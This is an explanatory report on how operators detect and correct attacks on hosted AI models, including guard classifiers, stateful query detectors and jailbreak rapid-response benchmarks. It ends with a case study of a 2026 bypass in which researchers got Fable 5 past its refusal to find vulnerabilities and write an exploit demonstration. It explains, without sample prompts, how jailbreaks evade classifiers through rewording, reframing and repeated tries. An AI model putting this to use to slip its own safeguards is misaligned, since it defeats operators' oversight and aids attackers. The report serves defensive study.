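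A honeypot is a deliberately vulnerable service that ordinary users have no reason to visit. Almost anything that arrives is therefore suspicious, so there are very few false alarms. This avoids the base-rate problem of finding a few attacks in a mass of legitimate traffic. Honeypots work best against attackers who try the same thing on every machine they can reach. They catch much less from an attacker who targets only one company, and an attacker who recognises a honeypot can avoid it.

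Operators can also rescan old files and logs when they learn something new. Suppose an analyst discovers in June that a program is malicious. If the antivirus company has kept records of the files its customers installed, it can search those records and find that the program first appeared in March. The search identifies customers who need help and shows more accurately when the exposure window began. It may also find earlier versions of the attack, which are useful for testing a correction.

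Rescanning is most precise when the operator knows what to look for. Rescanning with a general-purpose predictor brings back the base-rate problem. In the example above, running a corrected guard classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate over 30 days of logs would flag about 300,000 harmless exchanges. The new version may also miss the same attacks as the old one, in which case the rescan won't find them either. Finally, the operator can't rescan data that it has deleted or that never left a user's device.

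### Series of similar queries

The operator of a hosted predictor can sometimes notice an attacker's search before looking at any individual mistake. An attacker who can't see inside an image classifier may change a picture slightly, see how the answer changes, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries so that the defender could recognise this process. *Blacklight* (2020) explains that such a history is informative because an attacker who wants only a small change to a picture must submit at least two nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely do. Attackers later found ways around early detectors of this kind.

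Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tried a different measure. Their detector, GWAD, ignores how similar two pictures are and compares successive changes. Represent each picture as a long list of numbers, and call three queries in a row x₁, x₂ and x₃. The changes between them are

δ₁ = x₂ − x₁ and δ₂ = x₃ − x₂.

The measure, which Park and colleagues call delta similarity, is the cosine of the angle between δ₁ and δ₂. It is 1 if both changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

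To see why this reveals a search, suppose the three queries are one picture x with different random noise added: x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃. The picture cancels out, leaving δ₁ = u₂ − u₁ and δ₂ = u₃ − u₂. Long lists of random numbers are almost always nearly at right angles to each other and nearly equal in length. The two changes therefore have only u₂ in common, with opposite signs, and the cosine comes out at

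−|u|² / (√2|u| × √2|u|) = −½.

The result does not depend on what the picture shows. In the experiments, one common attack produced values concentrated at −0.5, 1 and −1, and another produced a strong peak at about −0.71. Ordinary sequences of pictures gave widely scattered values.

GWAD collects the last 256 values, counts how many fall into each of 201 narrow ranges, and gives the counts to a small neural network, which classifies the sequence as ordinary or as a particular kind of attack. Collecting 256 values takes 258 queries in a row. One attack in the experiments needed 2,221 queries on average to succeed, so the detector would usually have enough values long before the attacker finished.

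Park and colleagues trained the network on a standard collection of small pictures and tested it on two classifiers it had not seen. It detected each of six attacks at least 99.4% of the time. On one of them, two earlier detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, managed only 24% and 38%. GWAD also detected two attacks missing from its training data every time. The false-positive rates depended heavily on what ordinary users were sending:

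| Harmless pictures | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled photographs of many subjects | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Night-time pictures from aircraft | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% |
| Faces from successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

Even the lowest nonzero false-positive rate would produce 3,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives 10 million photographs daily. The detector is unusable on film frames without a second check, because successive frames differ only slightly.

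*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a two-step detector. It first picks out groups of similar queries, then checks whether the probabilities that the classifier assigned to its answers are related over time. They are related in an attack because the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers. Frames from a surveillance camera may look just as similar, but nobody chose them in response to the classifier. On mixed sequences, the two-step system detected all the attacks with a false-positive rate of 6%, while existing detectors caught 97% of them with a false-positive rate of 42%.

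Attackers can hide a series of attack queries among ordinary ones or split it across several accounts. When there were ten ordinary pictures for every attack query, GWAD on its own detected almost nothing. Park and colleagues added a filter that discards pictures unlike any recent one, and detection returned to more than 99%. Such a filter doesn't help if attackers use a private copy of the predictor to search for an attack, or take a working jailbreak from a forum and succeed on the first attempt.

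A stored series of queries is still useful after an attack succeeds, because its last entries probably include the input that worked. *SEA* (2023), a system for investigating attacks from logged queries, can also recognise which attack method produced a series, which can help an operator tell whether a second incident is a new attack or an old one repeated. Two attacks in a public software library were especially easy to identify because bugs made them send duplicate queries more than half the time.

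### What blocked inputs can't teach

When a predictor blocks something harmless, the mistake is often harder to discover than when it lets an attack through. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied a learner with this problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. In apple tasting, unlike ordinary online learning, the learner is given the right answer only if it accepts an item. Someone sorting apples can bite into one to find out whether it is good, but will never know about the apples they threw away.

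If a spam filter delivers a spam message, the recipient may report it, but if it sends a real message to a junk folder that nobody opens, neither the recipient nor the operator learns of the mistake. Likewise, a guard classifier that blocks a question about a virus prevents the events that might have shown whether the person asking was a student or a terrorist.

This missing feedback can be expensive. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner which makes no random choices can keep its mistakes to roughly

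√(L × T × log T),

where T is the number of inputs and L is the Littlestone dimension. For some kinds of rule, no such learner can do substantially better. Take L = 10, which with full feedback would mean at most 10 mistakes however many inputs arrive. Leaving out constant factors, the apple-tasting limit is about 960 mistakes over 10,000 inputs and about 11,750 over a million. The learner still improves, since the limit falls from nearly 10% of inputs to just over 1%, but it may never stop making mistakes. *Apple Tasting* (2024) shows that the Littlestone dimension also governs the problem when no candidate rule is always right, which is closer to the situation of a real guard classifier.

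To learn about rejected items, a learner has to accept some of them. An email provider could deliver a small random sample of the messages it would normally block and see what recipients do with them, though this would let through a little more spam. An operator can't reasonably answer a random sample of requests for help with biological weapons, so the easiest way to get this information is unavailable for the most dangerous subjects. People can read blocked requests and judge whether they look harmless, and users can appeal, but both give an opinion about the request rather than evidence of what would have happened if it had been answered.

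Harris, Podimata and Wu describe the same difficulty for lenders in *Strategic Apple Tasting*. A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and applicants adjust their applications to suit the lender's rule. An operator who keeps correcting a predictor risks gradually blocking too much, because each missed attack that is discovered gives a reason to tighten the predictor, while the operator never sees most of the evidence for loosening it.

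In the apple-tasting model, accepting an item always reveals the right answer. Real operators are worse off, because they may never discover a jailbreak or a spying program that gets through.

### Labels that arrive late

Many attacks are eventually discovered. In machine learning, an example's label is the verdict attached to it, here harmful or harmless, and the label delay is the time between the attack and the correct label. In payment fraud, the delay lasts at least until the cardholder checks a statement and complains. For malware, it may last until the program does something visible or an analyst happens to examine it.

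Such delays leave mislabeled attacks in the data used for retraining. Suppose each successful attack has a 5% chance of being discovered on any given day, which makes the average delay 20 days. An operator who retrains every week on that week's data will have found only about a fifth of the week's attacks. The rest will be labeled harmless, and the predictor will learn to let them through. If the operator waits 30 days before using the data, about 21% of the attacks will still be mislabeled, compared with about 5% after 60 days.

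Waiting for better labels lengthens the exposure window, but only "harmless" labels need time, because a new one means only that nobody has complained yet. An operator can therefore train on new attacks as soon as someone confirms them and take the harmless examples from older data, though older data will contain less of what ordinary users are doing now.

Late labels also make a predictor look better than it is. The number of known attacks in the most recent week is always too low, and the undercount is largest when a new attack has just begun to spread. An operator who watches only the rate of confirmed attacks may therefore see no change when a correction would help most. The 5% chance of discovery is optimistic, since it rests on the assumption that somebody eventually finds every attack.

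### Data the operator doesn't keep

Nearly all these methods depend on records, and there are good reasons not to keep them. Encryption also limits what the records can contain. A monitor watching encrypted network traffic can see where data is going, how much there is and when it was sent, but can't read it. In a messaging service where only the sender and recipient can decrypt messages, the operator has to rely on such patterns and on recipients who report messages.

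Privacy agreements impose a similar limit on language models. Many business customers want zero data retention, under which the operator analyses prompts and responses as they pass through and then discards them. A guard classifier can still work because it needs only the current exchange. But the operator can't compare sessions a week apart, rescan old logs or label a conversation later.

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required prompts and outputs from its most capable models, including Fable 5, to be retained for 30 days, even for customers who had previously had zero retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Staff could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. At the discovery rate in the earlier calculation, about a fifth of successful attacks would be discovered only after the records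 were due for automatic deletion, so those records would be gone unless the company had already kept them for an investigation.

Customers in regulated industries found even 30 days of data retention difficult to accept, and both Anthropic and OpenAI designed systems that monitor data without giving their staff access to it. OpenAI announced its system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. The data stays in storage that the customer controls or that is encrypted with the customer's keys, and automated systems search it for patterns across related interactions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that OpenAI had not published the technical details, so outsiders could not yet check whether the system could trace such patterns without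 anyone at OpenAI reading the conversations.

Anthropic's version is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the conversations, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons or the use of stolen credentials. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 until the system was ready, so it presumably could not compare those customers' sessions in the meantime. A public beta was running by late November 2026.

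Under this system, alerts go to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers must therefore provide the staff to handle them. If a bank's employees have 200,000 exchanges a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of them would produce 200 false alarms daily. The bank's staff may judge these alerts better than Anthropic's could, since they know what their colleagues are supposed to be working on. But the system relies on the customer to act, and is least reliable when the person misusing the model is also the one who reads the alerts.

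These automated systems may detect a new jailbreak without giving the operator any examples to train on. Pogorelec reports that the alerts from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards contain no prompts or responses, that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations, and that the data is not used to train models or classifiers. OpenAI's customers can choose to share the relevant conversations, but if nobody does, the operator has to find the same attack somewhere else before it can correct the predictor.

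## Turning a few observed attacks into a corrected predictor

Suppose an operator finds one successful jailbreak in its logs and a person confirms it. Blocking that exact message is easy but achieves little, because the attacker can reword it. A useful correction has to stop attacks that nobody has sent yet without blocking ordinary users, and the operator has only a handful of examples to build it from.

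### Four kinds of correction

The quickest correction is a blocklist, which stops exact copies of known attacks, or a pattern rule, which stops any input that contains a certain arrangement of characters, much as signatures did in early antivirus scanners. An engineer can write a rule in minutes without changing the predictor, and deleting the rule undoes the correction completely. But the rule covers only the variations its author foresaw.

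An operator can also store confirmed attacks and have the system compare each new input with them. The system finds the stored examples closest in meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from each text so that similar texts get similar numbers. If the match is close, the system can block the input, or show the examples to the guard classifier or the main model as guidance. Adding or deleting an example takes effect immediately. However, the lookup adds time and cost to every request, including harmless ones.

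Retraining the guard classifier takes longer, but the retrained classifier can learn what a group of attacks has in common and recognise it in inputs that don't closely resemble any stored example. The operator can undo the change by restoring the previous version. Ming and colleagues train each version of Sangfor's guard from the same base model, on all the data kept so far, so a bad training round doesn't carry over into later versions.

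The operator could instead retrain the main model. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *AdaptiveGuard* that this is expensive and can make the model less creative. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) add in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* that frequent retraining may make a model forget other things it has learned, and that a company with several specialised models may have to correct each one. Having to correct several models is less of a problem when retraining a guard, since one guard can protect them all.

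| Correction | Time to make | What it covers | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist or pattern rule | Minutes | Copies, and variations the author foresaw | Delete the rule |
| Examples retrieved at run time | Minutes, once the examples exist | Inputs similar to the stored examples | Delete the examples |
| Retrained guard classifier | Hours (16 to 24 at Sangfor) | Inputs that share what the training examples have in common | Restore the previous guard |
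| Retrained main model | Usually the longest | Potentially every use of the model | Restore the previous model, losing any other improvements |

An operator can combine these methods, for example by using a rule to block exact copies of an attack during the hours it takes to retrain the guard, then deleting the rule.

### The Rapid Response experiment

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a defence can learn from a few examples. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, built RapidResponseBench, a benchmark that gives a defence a few successful jailbreaks, lets it adapt, and measures how often new jailbreaks of the same kind still work.

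The benchmark assumes that the operator can recognise a harmful answer only after the model has sent it, perhaps because the service displays each answer as the model writes it. In the experiment, a large language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The defences were therefore given confirmed examples, but finding such examples is a large part of a real operator's work.

Each system tested combined a main model with Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that checked users' prompts. The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and two much smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The attacks came from six published families of jailbreak. For each family, the team generated attacks using three sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplied the examples, the second tested the corrected system, and the third tested it against an altered version of the family, which represented an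 attacker who adjusts a known method after the operator blocks it. No request appeared in more than one set, so a defence couldn't do well just by memorising the requests.

One example is very little to train a classifier on, so all five defences relied on generated variants. Peng and colleagues call this technique jailbreak proliferation. They gave a language model one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the jailbreak's method, then wrote a new attack that applied it to the new request. With 1,000 attempts per family, this produced about 6,000 training examples, or about 5,000 for GPT-4o, because one family never worked on it.

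The five defences used the variants in different ways:

- **Pattern rules.** A language model writes a rule for each attack. It has up to five tries to produce one that matches the attack without matching any of a set of harmless prompts.
- **Fine-tuned guard.** The team retrains the guard classifier on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- **Embedding classifier.** A simple statistical classifier learns to separate the embeddings of attacks from those of harmless prompts.
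- **Guard with examples.** The system retrieves the five stored attacks most similar to the new prompt and shows them to the guard.
- **Defensive suffix.** A language model writes short safety reminders, and the system attaches a suitable one to the user's prompt before the main model reads it.

With one observed example per family, the fine-tuned guard cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by an average of 99.6% across the main models, and that of altered attacks by 93.6%. Pattern rules cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by more than 93% after one example, but they lost far more of their effect than the guard did when the attacks changed.

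All five defences refused more harmless prompts than the original system did, by a margin that Peng and colleagues considered acceptable. The fine-tuned guard added very few refusals. After training it, the team adjusted its threshold to keep its refusal rate on the training data unchanged, so it stopped more attacks by distinguishing them better from harmless prompts. However, its harmless training prompts came from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations as the test prompts, so it might refuse more often on a service whose users write differently.

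### Why fine-tuning generalised better than pattern rules

A pattern rule depends on the exact characters an attacker used. If a spam filter blocks every message that contains "cheap watches" and a web address, a spammer can write "affordable timepieces" and get through. Adding rules covers more phrases, but each rule still matches only its own phrase. A classifier trained on a thousand such messages, each selling something different, does better by learning what they share, such as an unexpected offer followed by a link, than by relying on any one phrase. A reworded message will probably share those features too.

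The experiment fits this explanation. Averaged over the original and altered kinds, 12% of attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned guard without generated variants, and about 1.3% succeeded with 1,000 attempts to generate variants per family. When Peng and colleagues used fewer variants, they repeated examples to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from variety rather than extra training. When the defense used pattern rules instead, the variants only halved the success rate.

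Learning from variants can't fully explain why fine-tuning did better on altered attacks, because the embedding classifier also learned from variants and did much worse. That classifier draws a simple boundary through embeddings from a small model that stays fixed. Fine-tuning changes the guard model itself, which Meta had already trained to recognise harmful requests. The experiment did not separate the effect of updating the model from the effect of Meta's earlier training, so either may be responsible.

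The results suggest that one example can be enough, provided another model can imitate it well. Some variants in the experiment were useless because the generator had turned a harmful request into a harmless one. When the strongest generator replaced the weakest, about 40% fewer attacks got past the fine-tuned guard, although results did not improve steadily across the models in between. Sangfor's update system also failed on 1 of its 15 threats because the attack used a language that the generating models handled badly. After two unsuccessful rounds, the system passed the problem to the company's staff.

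### Retrained guards and newer attacks

Yang and colleagues tried to automate the step from noticing an attack to learning from it. Their guard, AdaptiveGuard, flags prompts that are very different from its training data and trains on them, changing only a small share of its parameters. It is about a sixtieth the size of Llama Guard, which has 8 billion parameters. Against a series of new attacks, AdaptiveGuard reached its best performance in 2 to 38 training steps, with a median of 2, while Llama Guard took 4 to 44, with a median of 4. These counts measure only computation and exclude the time spent waiting for enough attacks to arrive.

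A guard that adapts only to unusual prompts will miss harmful ones written in ordinary language. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past Sangfor's guard in live use. They scored each guard with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed attacks and false positives. AdaptiveGuard scored between 92 and 95 on three jailbreaks with distinctive styles, but 19 on a kind of misinformation about territorial disputes, because nothing in the wording triggered an update. Sangfor's guard, which updates after a person confirms a threat, scored 99 on the same misinformation.

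These tests came mostly from real customer traffic, so they are better evidence about current threats than a benchmark of old attacks. To test whether the guard had learned more than its own customers' habits, Ming and colleagues also reproduced three published attacks that used the same general methods as the three jailbreaks, and kept them out of the training data. Over six updates, the guard's scores on these attacks rose from 75, 82 and 71 to 94, 97 and 92. However, Sangfor starts with at least 30 examples of each threat, so its results don't confirm that one example is enough.

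### Retrieving examples at run time

Retrieval lets an operator respond to a new attack without retraining anything. Chen and colleagues' system, Safety Context Retrieval, starts with 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a suitable refusal. When a new attack appears, the operator adds examples of it, also paired with refusals. For each user's prompt, the system retrieves a few similar examples and gives them to the main model before it answers.

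Chen and colleagues tested this on three main models with three attacks, two of them from RapidResponseBench, and stored 100 examples of each attack. Averaged over the models, the attacks' success rates fell from 13.3% to zero, from 58.3% to 9.7%, and from 53.4% to 20.4%. A fixed set of examples, chosen without knowledge of the third attack, reduced that attack's success rate only to 40.8%.

With only 8 to 16 stored examples, the lookup found the right kind almost every time for two of the attacks, including the one that still succeeded 20.4% of the time. But the examples helped some main models more than others. That attack's success rate fell from 52% to 10.2% on Llama 3.1, but only from 42.9% to 32.6% on Qwen. The system also slows down every answer. On a standard test of general knowledge, processing time rose from 49 to 81 seconds, and memory use nearly doubled.

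Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, store the main model's internal activity instead of the text of an attack. Their system treats a prompt as suspicious if the activity it produces is closer to that of past attacks than to that of harmless prompts. A second model then drafts an answer, a third reviews it, and the system stores the outcome for future comparisons. Detection improved over ten rounds of attacks but stayed flat when the team switched off memory updates.

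The system's detection rate varied widely by attack and model. On Llama 3 8B, it caught every prompt from one kind of attack but only 32% from another. On Mistral 7B, it caught 92% of the second kind. The stored activity is specific to one model, so an operator has to build a separate memory for each main model and can't assume that the system will work equally well on all of them.

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, measured how detection improves as a system observes more attacks. Their system checks both prompts and answers. When the prompt check misses an attack and the answer check catches it, the system stores the prompt in memory. The prompt check caught 3.3% of attacks when the memory was empty and 80% after the system had processed about 90 attacks.

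How quickly the memory helps depends on the type of attack. A few stored examples brought detection close to 100% for several jailbreaks that reuse a fixed template. Detection remained much weaker for two other attacks that rewrite the prompt on each attempt, because the new prompts had less in common with the stored ones. Ming and colleagues make the same criticism of memory-based defences generally, arguing that an attack has to occur before it can be stored and that the stored example gives little protection against variants.

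The memory can also grow only when the answer check catches an attack that the prompt check missed. Chang and colleagues tested the complete system, with a well-stocked memory, on jailbreaks known to produce harmful answers. The prompt check missed 13.7% of them, and the answer check caught only 15.9% of those misses, so the system could not learn from the rest.

The checks are slow and expensive for a large service. A harmless exchange passes through both, which together take about ten seconds and cost about $0.009. At 10 million exchanges a day, the checks would cost about $90,000 daily. The system also wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts in the test, versus 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. At the same volume, it would flag about 160,000 harmless exchanges a day, compared with about 10,000 for Llama Guard 4.

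### Correcting an image classifier in the cloud

The same approach works, with similar limits, on pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier misidentify them. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) describes a cloud-based defence that faces new attacks one after another. For each attack, it receives ten correctly labelled altered pictures from every category the classifier recognises, which means 100 pictures for 10 categories and 1,000 for 100. The pictures could come from the operator's security staff, its users, or automated searches of the web.

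Wang and colleagues leave the original classifier unchanged and add a second one for altered pictures. A small network sets how much weight each classifier's answer gets. When a new attack arrives, the system adds a new set of categories to the second classifier's final layer. A dog altered by the third attack then belongs to a different category from a dog altered by the second, though both count as "dog" in the final answer. The earlier layers don't change, since training them on so few pictures could make them fit accidental details. The system also keeps the average features of each category under each attack and includes them in later training, so that it can still handle old attacks without storing all their pictures.

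In a test with 100 categories, the undefended classifier got almost every altered picture wrong, while the defended system got 82% to 84% right against each of nine attacks. On ordinary pictures, the defended system got 88.1% right, compared with 89.8% for the undefended classifier.

Those nine attacks were closely related, which made the task easier. In a separate test with ten categories, a defence trained only on the first attack already classified about 72% of pictures correctly under four attacks it had not been trained on. Adapting to four more attacks raised this to 77%.

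Accuracy fell when the attacks varied more. In another ten-category test, average accuracy over all attacks seen so far dropped from 94.5% after the first attack to 78.2% after the ninth. A version with plenty of examples and memory, and a separate defence model for each attack, reached 95.2%. A few examples therefore produced a useful correction each time, but over nine attacks the limits on data and memory lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points.

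### What the experiments cannot show

The six attack families in RapidResponseBench were public before the experiment. The language models guarding the prompts or generating the variants may have read about some of them during training, and an entirely new attack method might be harder to recognise or imitate. Sangfor's threats were new to its guard, which partly addresses this concern. But Ming and colleagues measured how well each update handled the kind of attack that had prompted it, not how attackers responded.

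Peng and colleagues also chose the altered attacks themselves, as part of the benchmark, and nobody studied the corrected guard to find a variation it would miss. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that language-model defences with strong results on fixed benchmarks have failed once attackers could adapt to them. In the image experiments, the attacker knew the design of the original classifier but did not know about the defence.

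Chang and colleagues ran a limited test with an attacker who adapts. They had a language model replace words with synonyms to make attacks look less like the stored prompts. More attacks got past the check against stored prompts, but a second check, which compares each prompt with summaries of known methods, kept overall detection high. They designed the rewriting to evade only the first check, so an attacker who tried to evade both might do better.

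Even without adapting, an attacker can succeed by trying many times. Attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeed 1.3% of the time on average. If each attempt independently had that chance, 100 attempts would have a 73% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an operator may close the account before the hundredth attempt, but the benchmark measures neither effect.

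RapidResponseBench tests a single correction that covers all six attack families, but a real operator has to correct the same guard repeatedly, and each update may weaken its protection against earlier attacks. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a response system works may be able to design attacks that exploit it.

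## Updating a predictor that runs on the operator's servers

A corrected predictor provides protection only after it replaces the old one. Replacing a predictor is easiest when it runs on the operator's servers, because the operator can do so without asking users to do anything, and can restore the old version just as easily if the new one causes problems.

### What hosting makes easier

Every query to a hosted predictor passes through the operator's servers, so the operator can log it unless a privacy agreement forbids this. The logs help the operator identify who used an attack, collect variations of it for training, and check whether a correction would have stopped them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes Fable 5's 30-day retention rule to the need to study and respond to jailbreaks.

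The operator can also act before it has a correction. It can slow down an account that sends hundreds of similar requests, close the account, switch off the feature under attack, or take the whole model offline. It can do all of this without understanding how the attack works, so withdrawing access can end the exposure window within hours even if retraining takes weeks.

Attackers have to send every attempt to the operator, who can count the attempts and charge for them. With an on-device copy, they could practise on the exact system in private.

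A public challenge gives an idea of how many attempts an attacker might need. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the challenge, in which participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an early guard. Of the 339 who got past the guard on the first question, only four managed all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. The participants also had an automated grader that scored their answers, which a real attacker would lack, and a real operator might close an attacker's account long before 33 hours had passed. But Anthropic cautions that its deployed guards may be easier to get past, because they are smaller than the ones in the challenge and designed to produce fewer false positives.

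### Old versions that stay in use

Developers often sell a model through other companies' clouds as well as their own service, and a correction may not reach all of them at once. Tom's Hardware reported that when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, it came back first on Anthropic's own products, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Attackers could not exploit the delay, because the model had been offline everywhere. If the clouds had still been running the old version, an attacker could have moved to whichever one updated last.

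Some business customers ask to stay on a fixed version of a predictor, a practice called pinning, because they have tested their own software with that version and don't want its behaviour to change. But a pinned guard classifier also keeps its known weaknesses, and if it protects a public chatbot, anyone can exploit them. The operator can set a date for retiring the old version, or correct it anyway and risk breaking the customer's software.

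Updates to a guard don't cover customers who use the model without one. After a manual check, Anthropic lets some organisations with a legitimate need use its models without the real-time guards. An attacker who stole such an organisation's access key, the code that identifies its software to Anthropic, would avoid every correction made to the guards. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys, particularly on black markets. Theft of the model itself would be worse, because the thief could run it on other servers with no guard and no logging.

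### The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a hosted model within hours but took more than two weeks to bring it back with a correction. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructed the first days from interviews with people on several sides. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reported the government's first demand, as a source at Anthropic described it. Times in the table are US Eastern.

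| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. A few partners get Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. | Anthropic |
| By 11 June | Amazon researchers find a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon notifies Anthropic. | Herrera and Nolan |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the US Treasury secretary about the bypass. | Herrera and Nolan |
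| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. | Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order that bars foreign nationals from both models. | Anthropic |
| 12 June, by 10 p.m. | Anthropic has taken both models offline for all users. | Herrera and Nolan |
| 26 June | The government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. | Anthropic |
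| 30 June | The government lifts the controls. | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new guard classifier. | Anthropic |

The order covered only foreign nationals. Under US export rules, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. An operator can block a specific group only if it can identify that group's members, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

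The bypass was open to the public for less than four days, from the release to the shutdown. Retraining and negotiation then took up to 18 days, during which nobody could use Fable 5 at all, with or without the bypass. Because retraining and negotiation overlapped, the dates don't show how long it took to build the new classifier.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the government, in its letter lifting the controls, reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included telling the government about malicious activity.

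### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the model may still give some information in a very small share of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure does not measure protection against other techniques. Hall (2026), writing for the bug-bounty company 0DIN in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 at launch, and the figure doesn't show how many of them still do. If attackers used ten techniques equally often and each worked half the time, blocking 99% of the attempts that used one technique would lower the overall success rate from 50% to about 45%. That gain would disappear if attackers switched from the blocked technique to the other nine.

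The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the increase. At launch, all of Fable 5's classifiers together triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. But an average over all users would hide a large increase for programmers. Anthropic promised to refine the cybersecurity classifier, and in August it reduced false positives in biology.

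A false positive on Fable 5 disrupts the user less than an outright refusal would, because the system tells the user about the block and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. But this fallback makes the security benefit harder to judge. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified in Amazon's report. If so, an attacker whose request is diverted may get similar help from Opus 4.8, and the block matters mainly if the bypass could also have given the attacker access to abilities that only Fable 5 has.

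Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Because that judgement includes the version that Amazon's researchers got past, it is little evidence of what the new classifier added. The public also has the judgement through Anthropic. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* mentions reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, which makes such testing hard for outsiders to check.

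### The safety margin

Anthropic trains Fable 5's guard classifiers to distinguish four groups of cybersecurity requests:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk work, such as breaking into a system to test its security, is dangerous in the wrong hands but routine for professionals.
- Low-risk work includes finding vulnerabilities that other widely available tools can already find.
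- Benign work includes debugging and installing security patches.

The classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two groups. Anthropic considers the low-risk group acceptable in principle, but the classifiers still block a large share of it, along with some benign requests. These extra blocks are the safety margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A margin weakens jailbreaks by blocking requests that score somewhat below the usual threshold. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly harmful) and, without a margin, blocks scores of 70 or more. An attacker who rewords a harmful request so that its score falls from 85 to 60 gets an answer. If the operator lowers the threshold to 40, the same rewording fails, and the attacker has to get the score below 40. But the lower threshold also blocks an honest programmer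 whose request scores 45.

With the lower threshold, an attacker who can take only 10 points off a score can get an answer to a request that scored 45. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, because the attacker gets only an answer the operator would have been willing to allow. A minor jailbreak is useful to an adaptive defence because it alerts the operator to a weakness and provides an example for retraining, possibly before anyone has used the same method to do harm.

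However, a large margin makes it harder to agree on what counts as a security failure. Outsiders can see that someone got around a safeguard's refusal, but they can't tell how much that matters unless they know where the operator draws the line between harmful and merely doubtful requests.

### How serious was the bypass?

Fable 5 had refused to review software for security problems, but it identified vulnerabilities when Amazon's researchers presented the task differently. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous this was.

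Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The National Security Agency (NSA) helped review the problem and told the White House it believed people could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

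Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed involved a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. It later ran the cases from Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

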